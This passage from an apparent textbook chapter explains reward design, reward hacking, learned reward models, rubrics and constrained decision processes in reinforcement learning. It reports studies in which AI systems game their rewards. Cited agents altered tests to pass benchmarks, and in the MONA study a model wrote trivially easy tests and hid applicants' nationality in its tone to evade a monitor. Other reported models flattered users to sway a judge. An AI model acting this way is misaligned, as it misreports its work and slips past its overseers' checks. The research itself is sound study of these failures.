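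The gap between goals and rewards shrank to one answer out of 15 in one follow-up and disappeared in another. In the first, the videos showed when facts became false, and five people got 73.3% of goals and 66.7% of rewards right. In the second, 15 people worked only on the suitcase task and scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions. They got 66.7% right in both formats.

The remaining 15 people in the main study chose which of three videos matched a given objective. They chose correctly for 93.3% of goals and 91.1% of rewards, but 86.7% found goals easier in both the writing and the prediction task. Writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and participants rated the workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals.

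These samples are small, and each task was simple and deterministic, with six or seven facts and four or five actions. The robots also couldn't get stuck in loops, which rules out the error that shaping often causes.

Experts make that error too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants wrote rewards as four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have been enough for any of the available algorithms,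 but 97% of participants added shaping.

Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under the reward performed worse than the best policy under the true measure. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards worked, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, because an agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on almost every step, even though the values seem to rank the four conditions sensibly.

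Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned that the algorithm would add up the rewards over time. The delivery robot's designer made the same mistake by adding 2 to the reward for every step, which made the longer route score higher.

Trial and error can also produce a reward that suits only one algorithm or setting. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on the same task and found almost no correlation (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1) between how the rewards ranked at a discount factor of 0.99 and how they ranked at 0.8. With one reward, the agent was well fed for a total of 5,000 to 20,000 training steps at 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 at 0.8. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over another that did much better with at least one of three standard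 algorithms.

DeepMind (2020) attributed loophole-seeking behaviour to errors in specifying the task rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. The distinction is useful, but a designer who judges a reward by watching what one algorithm learns from it cannot easily tell the two apart. The evidence from Booth and colleagues comes from a single small task, so the extent of the problem may differ in others.

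### When one reward can stand in for another

Suppose the owner's true weight for a crossing is 5. The delivery robot's score is then 2 + 4p under the stated reward and 2 − p under the true reward, where p is the probability that it takes the wet route. Any increase in p therefore raises the stated score while lowering the true one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, base their formal definition on such reversals. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. In a given environment and for a given set of policies, the two are *hackable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

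J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the return under one can never lower it under the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the stated reward counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the stated reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable as long as the robot's choices are never random. If they can be random, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 on average under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores 0 under the stated reward and 1 under the true one, so the two rewards rank these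 robots in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, over all policies including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on expected return being linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point, and each reward function as the direction in which its score rises fastest. If two such directions differ, some small step raises one score and lowers the other, and such a step is possible from a random policy because its action probabilities can be adjusted slightly.

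The problem remains even if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because small adjustments are still possible within those sets. But for a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable reward that is not constant and differs from the true one. A designer who wants a safe substitute therefore has to limit which policies the system can choose or how hard it optimises.

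The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A hackable reward may not lead to hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the stated and true rewards rank differently. The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as when a policy scores badly at washing dishes but solves climate change. It is more worrying when the stated and true scores rise together at first and the true score then collapses, because the early success may persuade the designer to trust the reward. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened.

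*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, which compares the optimised system with a base policy. The stated reward must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the stated reward produces a lower true return than the base policy does. Suppose the base policy is that of human couriers, who take the wet route 5% of the time and have a true return of 1.95. A robot that always takes the wet route has a true return of 1, so it is reward hacking. A robot whose rate rises from 1% to 4% becomes worse for the owner, but it is not reward hacking, because its true return of 1.96 is still higher than the couriers'. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and also describes it as less strict.

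### How much a safe reward would have to specify

The definition by Skalse and colleagues does not indicate how much harm a mistake could do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed reward for outcomes would cause a catastrophe. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. A capable agent could loosen the thresholds and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid open to a serious blackout. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any software change accepted.

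Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that the stated reward r̂ must contain about the true reward r\*. It uses three quantities:

- V† is the safety threshold, the lowest expected true reward that doesn't count as catastrophic. It can be no higher than the value of the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of people's wishes, which would typically be useless but harmless.
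- ε describes what happens when a capable system optimises a reward chosen without any knowledge of people's wishes. It is the average true reward plus half its standard deviation, for the best such choice.
- a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face.

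If the system's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/a) × KL(V† ‖ ε).

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much r̂ reveals about r\*, and KL(V† ‖ ε) is the divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V† and ε.

The theorem assumes that the designer fixes r̂ in advance, and that the system knows its environment and finds the best policy for r̂. It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Under these assumptions, the second factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome. Since that outcome may be unattainable, the designer needs a list of roughly 1/a alternatives. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need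 millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem doesn't establish such sizes. With V† = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and a = 0.000001, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than many photographs take up. Because the minimum depends on the logarithm of ε, ε would have to be astronomically small for one outcome to require terabytes. The case for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on how rarely an arbitrary goal would lead to anything people value.

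The independence assumption is also very strong, because it means that learning how bad one blackout would be tells us nothing about how bad another would be. A second theorem allows outcomes to form known groups with the same true reward, and a is then the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that a would still be tiny, but to do so they assume that similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a capable system could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely", 1/a would be close to 1.

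They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can improve on the uninformed policies if a KL penalty keeps the system close enough to those policies. Designers could also revise the reward as they see what the system does, although the main theorem assumes they don't.

### Programs that check answers

A program that compares answers with a key or runs tests on code is also a written reward function, often giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Such rewards are attractive because nobody has to judge each output, and there is no learned reward model for the system to exploit. But whoever writes the checks decides what they measure. A coding system can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers, and Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified the tests themselves to improve their benchmark results.

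In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of failure under controlled conditions with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote a solution. Another language model graded the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The solution's reward depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

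After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. It could then pass them with code that didn't solve the problem. Over ten training runs, its average reward was high, but its solutions did badly on separate, more thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve, and this instruction may have made the behaviour easier to learn.

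Their second experiment used loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the final reward depended on whether the decision matched an answer key. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

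The trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model conveyed nationality through its tone. It wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but stressed how little money was left over for an English applicant with the same figures. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's score dropped sharply.

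The monitor may not have taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training began.

### Replacing foresight with approval

In both experiments, the model did something in the first step that paid off only in the second. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes the incentive to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose each action for the whole return that follows. MONA keeps only the reward for the action aᵢ itself and adds an overseer's approval, A:

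r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing the action's results. The delivery robot's first step has a reward of −1 on either route, so the next reward alone doesn't favor either one. If the overseer approves of setting out on the dry route, the robot will do so, even though the wet route has the higher total reward.

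Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods using the same rewards. The test grades and the monitor's penalties served as approval. In the coding task, MONA earned less reward in training but wrote solutions that did better on the separate tests. In the loan task, MONA scored about as well as a system can without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

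The researchers also used a grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in to collect the reward twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not. With less accurate approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to finish the task, but some planning horizons still gave good results without cheating.

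How the overseer decides what to approve is crucial. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a frozen model made after reading the rewritten application. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone, because this led the frozen model to make more profitable decisions.

MONA also has no effect on single-step cheating, such as returning stored answers to known tests, and a system can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. Its main drawback is that a system will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, and MONA would probably have kept the program from learning it. In 2025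 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to try better monitoring first and to use MONA only where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

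## Learning a reward function from human judgements

MONA needs an overseer who can score each action, and a program that checks answers needs an answer key. For many tasks people have neither, but they can tell which of two results they prefer. The building's owner may not know whether a wet crossing is as bad as 3 extra steps or 20, but she can watch two deliveries and pick the better one. Reward learning turns many such choices into a reward function.

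### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers begin by collecting pairs. A person sees two outputs for the same task, such as two summaries of one article, and marks the better one. The developers then assume a formula that connects these choices to hidden scores. The usual choice is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that the person prefers A is

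P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Next, the developers train a network to produce the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is *maximum likelihood*, which means minimising the sum of −ln P over those choices. Finally, they optimise a policy against the trained network, usually with a KL penalty to keep the policy near the base policy. Developers can train cost models from comparisons in the same way. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model.

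Suppose a crossing is really as bad as 5 extra steps, so the wet route is worth 6 − 5 = 1 to the owner and the dry route is worth 2. By the formula, she picks the dry route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if she picks the dry route and 1.31 if she picks the wet one. Training works in the opposite direction, estimating the scores from her choices. If she compares the routes 100 times and picks the dry one 73 times, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(73/27), or about 0.99.

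Adding 1,000 to both scores doesn't change the result, because the formula uses only their difference. The learned scale therefore has no natural zero. A score of 7 means only that people would tend to prefer the output to one that scores 6, not that it is good or even acceptable.

The unit of the scores is also uncertain. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) includes a coefficient for how reliably the person picks the better option. This coefficient multiplies the scores, so the choices determine only the product. A gap of 1 in that product could come from a careful judge who sees a small difference or a careless one who sees a large difference. If the owner picks the dry route all 100 times, no finite gap fits best, because a larger one always makes her choices more probable.

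Jeon and colleagues treat comparisons as one case of a general rule, under which the probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen stopping over continuing, so a learning program can treat that as a comparison too.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The missing zero is harmless when each output gets a single score, but it can matter when the model scores every step. Suppose the owner compares clips of three steps each. Adding 2 to the reward for every step adds 6 to both clips, so her choices fit a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 per step equally well. With +1 per step, the robot does best by never delivering. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) met this problem in their experiments for *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They suspect it partly explains why researchers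 so often make every episode the same length.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain unknown about the reward function even with infinitely many comparisons. If people compare fragments of any length, and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known coefficient, the data determine the reward for every possible transition. If people compare only complete trajectories, the data cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping in which every starting state has the same potential. This ambiguity is harmless because such shaping does not change the ranking of policies.

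In both cases, the data do not constrain the reward for transitions that cannot occur in the training environment. If none of the owner's videos come from a building with stairs, a reward model that fits her choices perfectly may still assign any reward to driving down stairs.

A judge who never makes mistakes can reveal less about a reward function than one who sometimes does. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. A perfect judge of single outcomes always ranks the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the win is worth more than 10. A judge who errs more often on close calls reveals the sizes of the gaps as well as their order. Skalse and colleagues caution that this benefit depends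 heavily on the precise pattern of errors, and real people are unlikely to fit the assumed pattern exactly.

### Summed reward or regret

For clips of behaviour, there is also a dispute about what people compare. The standard assumption is that they compare the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people compare *regret*, the shortfall from the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

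V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)],

where V is the best return achievable from a state.

Suppose one clip shows the robot taking two steps from the depot along the dry route, and another shows it taking two steps from the depot in the wrong direction. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that the owner is equally likely to pick either. The best return from the depot is 2. After two good steps the best remaining return is 4, so the regret is 2 − (−2 + 4) = 0. After two bad steps the robot is ten dry steps from the customer and the best remaining return is 0, so the regret is 2 − (−2 + 0) = 4. The formula predicts that the owner picks the good clip 98% of the time if negated regret is the score.

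To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost a little for each move. Because the players had learned these rewards, the researchers could calculate regret and summed reward for every clip. On 1,812 choices by 50 people, the average test loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model's advantage is modest. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 57% for the choices people made, compared with 54% for the summed-reward model.

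The regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model when there were few comparisons, while both succeeded with many. The researchers collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model. Without that batch, it did worse than a policy that acts at random.

The way researchers ask partly determines what people compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game and found that untrained people's choices were closer to the regret model. Training people to calculate regret or summed reward moved their choices towards the corresponding model. In another experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards summed reward,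 while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. Developers can therefore adapt their instructions to suit a preference model, as well as choosing a model that suits how people already judge. This doesn't always help, since the summed-reward model learned comparatively poor policies from the choices of people trained to compare summed rewards.

The regret model also assumes that people know which behaviour is best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that developers often want AI for tasks where people don't know this. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that a dead-end corridor is a short cut and prefers a clip in which the robot heads down it. A program that has the correct map, and assumes that she knows it too, may infer that she highly values being in the corridor.

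Marklund and Van Roy propose a third quantity, the *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the person's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. The program learns this estimate as a separate function, so it can attribute the person's choice to a mistaken belief. They prove that, under two axioms, this approach recovers a reward function that matches the person's goals even if her beliefs are wrong. It also works if people compare only the summed rewards.

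### When the assumption is wrong

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people compare regret but developers assume they compare summed reward, the standard method learns an approximation of negated regret rather than a reward. For the delivery robot, each step along the dry route would score 0 and each step away from the customer −2. Maximising the total of these scores yields the same best policies as maximising the true reward, which may explain why the standard method often works. But if small errors make the learned scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the robot can gain by circling, as it can with badly designed shaping rewards.

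Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They prove that if people compare bootstrapped returns, the standard method can wrongly treat the value of being in a state as a reward. Their example has three states, which one can picture as a robot waiting for a parcel, carrying it and handing it over. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for each step of carrying and, say, 20 for a handover. If a parcel arrives on 1% of waiting steps, a robot that delivers every parcel receives a total reward of 19 per 102 steps on average.

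Carrying a parcel is valuable because a handover can follow, so the learned reward for carrying may be 1 per step instead of −1. The robot then scores about 0.2 per step if it delivers and 1 per step if it keeps the parcel forever. The true reward for keeping it forever is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

The two results differ partly because they concern different kinds of learned function. Knox and colleagues study one that scores transitions, so it can penalise the robot for keeping a parcel it could hand over. Marklund and colleagues study one that scores states, so carrying a parcel earns the same reward however long the robot has been carrying it. Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can learn value as if it were reward in general environments, but they prove that this leads to the worst possible behaviour only in the three-state example. They expect similar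 trouble wherever a valuable intermediate state is easy to revisit and the goal is not.

Language-model developers can mostly ignore this dispute for now because they usually treat a whole answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this effectively removes the differences between the models of human choice. The dispute matters more for agents that people judge on parts of a long task.

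### Wishes that the model's form rules out

A reward model cannot learn a preference that its form cannot express, however much data it is trained on. Suppose the owner wants exactly one wet trip a day, and the reward model adds separate scores for the morning and afternoon trips. She compares whole days and picks a day with one wet trip over an all-wet or all-dry day 90% of the time. Adding separate scores cannot express this XOR goal, so the best fit gives all four kinds of day the same score. The model then gives each option a 50% chance in every comparison, no matter how many comparisons she makes. A model that scores the whole day could learn her preference easily.

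Pooling judgements from different people can hide their preferences. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the best-fitting scores for short and long answers are equal, just as they would be if nobody had a preference. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert says that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into a single number. He also points out that preferences change. This applies even within one long labelling session, but the usual training method treats the examples as independent.

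### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

An *outcome reward model* gives a finished output a single score. That score can depend on any part of the output, but a low score for a 20-step proof doesn't show which step was wrong. A *process reward model* scores each step instead.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared process and outcome models on competition mathematics, using models based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral to train the process model, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The outcome model learned from whether each final answer was right, which a program could usually check.

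The researchers then generated up to 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems and used each reward model to pick the best one. The process model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06. The process model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome model did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer.

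The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of label, with the large process model supplying the labels instead of people. Step labels still worked better than outcome labels. Outcome labels from the large model worked better than those from checking the final answer, probably because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. But they used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. Training a policy against a reward model is a harder test, because the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

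Researchers also dispute whether step labels are necessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider tasks in which the total reward is the sum of step rewards, so a program can fit step rewards whose sums match the observed totals. They prove that learning from totals needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

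The proof requires the training data to cover the actions that the new policy takes in each state, which is a much weaker requirement than covering whole sequences. If a task consists of 20 choices between two options, random behaviour takes each option half the time but produces any particular sequence only about once in a million attempts. This advantage largely disappears for a language model whose state is all the text so far, because covering its final states means covering whole sequences. For long written reasoning, the theorem is therefore a weaker reason to abandon step labels than it might seem.

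Human step labels are expensive, so some developers estimate them by having a model complete a partial solution several times and counting how often it succeeds. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this score measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is valid, so a wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a cheaper compromise, in which someone checks only every k-th step.

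Process scores can also introduce errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as Lightman and colleagues did. Because the logarithm is never positive, a policy can raise its score by writing fewer steps, even if the omitted steps would have helped the reader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a process model may reward steps that only look plausible, and so teach a policy to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

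Recent work therefore tends to combine the two kinds of score. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable when the checking program is trustworthy, but too sparse to show which steps helped. It aims to add step scores without losing that reliability. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets step scores from a general-purpose model without training it to score steps. It cites the ProcessBench benchmark, where trained process models did worse than prompted language models on data unlike what the process models were trained on. Most of the evidence for step scoring comes from mathematics, where mistakes are relatively clear. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) calls it an open question whether the method will work as well in fields such as medicine and law.

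### Optimising too hard against a learned reward

A reward model is most accurate on outputs like those in its training data. As a policy moves away from these, it may produce outputs that the model scores too highly. This is *over-optimisation*, a form of reward hacking in which the model's score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, which let them measure the "true" score as often as they liked. They trained other reward models on its judgements and then optimised against those. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by generating n outputs and keeping the best, the change in the true score closely followed the formula

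d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. If a were 2 and b were 0.5, the true score would peak at a divergence of 4 nats and be back where it started at 16. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, and larger reward models allowed more improvement.

The problem has persisted since that study, which predates ChatGPT. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small language model to summarise texts and had a larger one compare its summaries with ones written by people. With a KL penalty, the trained model won 40.2% of these comparisons, at a divergence of 9.2 nats. Without the penalty, it won 7.2%, at 192.6 nats. *VeriGate* still lists reward hacking among the weaknesses of learned process rewards in 2026.

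Xu and colleagues also tested a remedy, making the reward model *pessimistic* about outputs that its data don't support. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly generate 64 summaries of a text. The highest-scoring summary is the most likely to be overrated, so they adjust the model to lower that summary's score relative to a reference summary. A second term in the loss keeps the model consistent with the human comparisons, so that it can't give everything a low score.

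With the pessimistic reward model and no KL penalty, the language model won 40.8% of comparisons at a divergence of 114 nats. Adding the penalty lowered the win rate to 36.0%. A large departure from the base policy therefore need not be harmful. It was harmful with the ordinary reward model because that model scored unfamiliar summaries too highly. The usual method, with its penalty, won 40.2% of comparisons, so the improvement is too small to mean much. The language model also had only about a billion parameters. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the usual method 91.8%.

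Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better output the higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training can be extremely slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy currently produces. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a reward model ranks every output correctly but scores all of the policy's current outputs between 0.500 and 0.501. Training then barely shifts the policy toward its better outputs. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores from 0.2 to 0.8 may train the policy faster. Since the spread depends on which outputs the policy produces, a good reward model for one language model can be a poor one for another.

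### Written rubrics

Developers can also write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model check each one. The weighted share of criteria that an answer meets can serve as its reward. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 2 for asking about medication and 1 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 6/8, or 0.75. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this reward has a meaningful zero, and a reader can see which criteria contributed to it. Zero means that the answer met none of them.

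In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and scientific questions. Another language model wrote a separate rubric for each question, guided by a reference answer. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best version scored up to about 30% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score instead of adding up the points, which makes the reward harder to trace to individual points.

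Rubrics can fail when they omit something important, just as the delivery reward omitted the wet floor. An answer may satisfy every item and still be confusing, or bury the urgent advice under ten other suggestions. A policy can also learn to influence the judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues report that their model learned to open by praising the user's question and to assess its own answer favourably. They added a rubric that penalised both.

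Some language models that judge whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference are even easier to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that these judges sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" with no answer after it.

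## Cost functions, penalties and constraints

Hand-written rewards, reward models and rubrics all put everything people care about into one score. A cost function lets a designer keep some of those things separate, but designers use the word "cost" in three ways.

A cost can be a quantity to minimise. If the delivery robot's cost is 1 for each step and −10 for a delivery, the wet route has a total cost of −6 and the dry route −2, so minimising cost ranks the routes exactly as maximising reward does. A cost can also be a penalty with a fixed weight, which is only a convenient way to write a reward, because the robot still maximises a single number. Finally, a cost can be used as a constraint, which keeps the expected total cost at or below a stated level and can express goals that no reward function can.

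### Bonuses, penalties and the end of an episode

Unlike turning rewards into costs, replacing a penalty for bad behaviour with a bonus for good behaviour can have a large effect if the system influences the length of an *episode*, a single run of the task.

If the owner gives the delivery robot a bonus of 2 for every dry step instead of penalising wet crossings, the robot can again earn more by wandering around than by delivering, unless there is a time limit. Penalties can instead lead the robot to end the episode early. Suppose a delivery is worth only 5, and the robot can end the episode in one step by dropping the parcel. The dry route returns 5 − 8 = −3 and dropping the parcel returns −1, so a robot that has to avoid the wet floor gets a higher return by dropping the parcel.

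*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that isolate these effects. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. It should keep going in the task where every step earns +1, and stop at once in the task where every step earns −1. The tasks expose a common bug in imitation learning, where a program infers a reward from demonstrations. Many such programs wrongly fix the value of the final state at zero, so the sign of the learned rewards determines whether the agent ends the episode early or prolongs it.

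Reward bias can make an imitation learning algorithm look better than it is. In experiments for *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with negative rewards learned to complete some simple tasks without any demonstrations, because finishing the task stopped the negative rewards. Agents with positive rewards left their tasks unfinished.

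Designers sometimes use the effect deliberately, by giving a simulated walking robot a bonus for every time step on which it hasn't fallen. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compared bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for a two-legged walker and found that 1 worked best. With no bonus, the robot struggled to discover even a basic gait. If the bonus was too large, the robot collected it and neglected the rest of the reward.

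Ending an episode as a punishment can also backfire, as Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a target under lunar gravity and reach it with an arm. They used *constraints as terminations* to enforce limits on speed, joint torque and other quantities. When the robot breaks a limit, the training algorithm multiplies its reward for that step and all later steps by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation. For a fall or similarly serious event, δ is 1, so the robot earns nothing more in that episode.

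The method assumes that rewards are positive, so that reducing them discourages violations. Suppose a step earns 1 for progress and a penalty of 3 for heavy power use, for a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.25 changes the total to −1.5. A violation with δ = 1 changes it to 0 and cancels all later penalties, so the robot gains by breaking the limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that power penalties and violations tend to occur together, because movements that use a lot of power often exceed the limits on torque and speed.

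They solve this by making every term in the reward zero or positive. Instead of losing reward for using power P, the robot earns exp(−P/μ), where μ sets the scale. This term is 1 when the robot uses no power and approaches 0 as power use rises, so a violation lowers the total reward but can't make it negative. They argue for this from the formula alone and did not train a second robot with ordinary penalties for comparison.

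### Constrained decision processes

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds cost functions C₁, …, C_K to an ordinary decision process, each with its own constraint level d₁, …, d_K. If J(π) is again a policy's expected return and J_k(π) is its expected total of cost k, the objective is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k.

A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return.

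Suppose the owner allows the delivery robot to take the wet route on at most 1% of deliveries. The expected return is 2 + 4p, where p is the probability of taking the wet route, so the best feasible policy has p = 0.01 and an expected return of 2.04. Always taking the dry route would return 2.

This policy has to be random. An ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained one may not, so a fixed penalty cannot replace the limit. As with the earlier limit of 5%, the robot always takes the wet route if the penalty is below 4 and always takes the dry route if it is above 4. At exactly 4, crossing on 1% of deliveries scores the same as crossing on all of them.

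### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to let the training algorithm adjust the penalty. For the delivery robot, the algorithm uses the *Lagrangian*

L(p, λ) = 2 + 4p − λ(p − 0.01).

The *multiplier* λ is a penalty coefficient that can change but never falls below zero. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, using the reward minus λ times the cost. It then measures the cost and updates the multiplier,

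λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d)),

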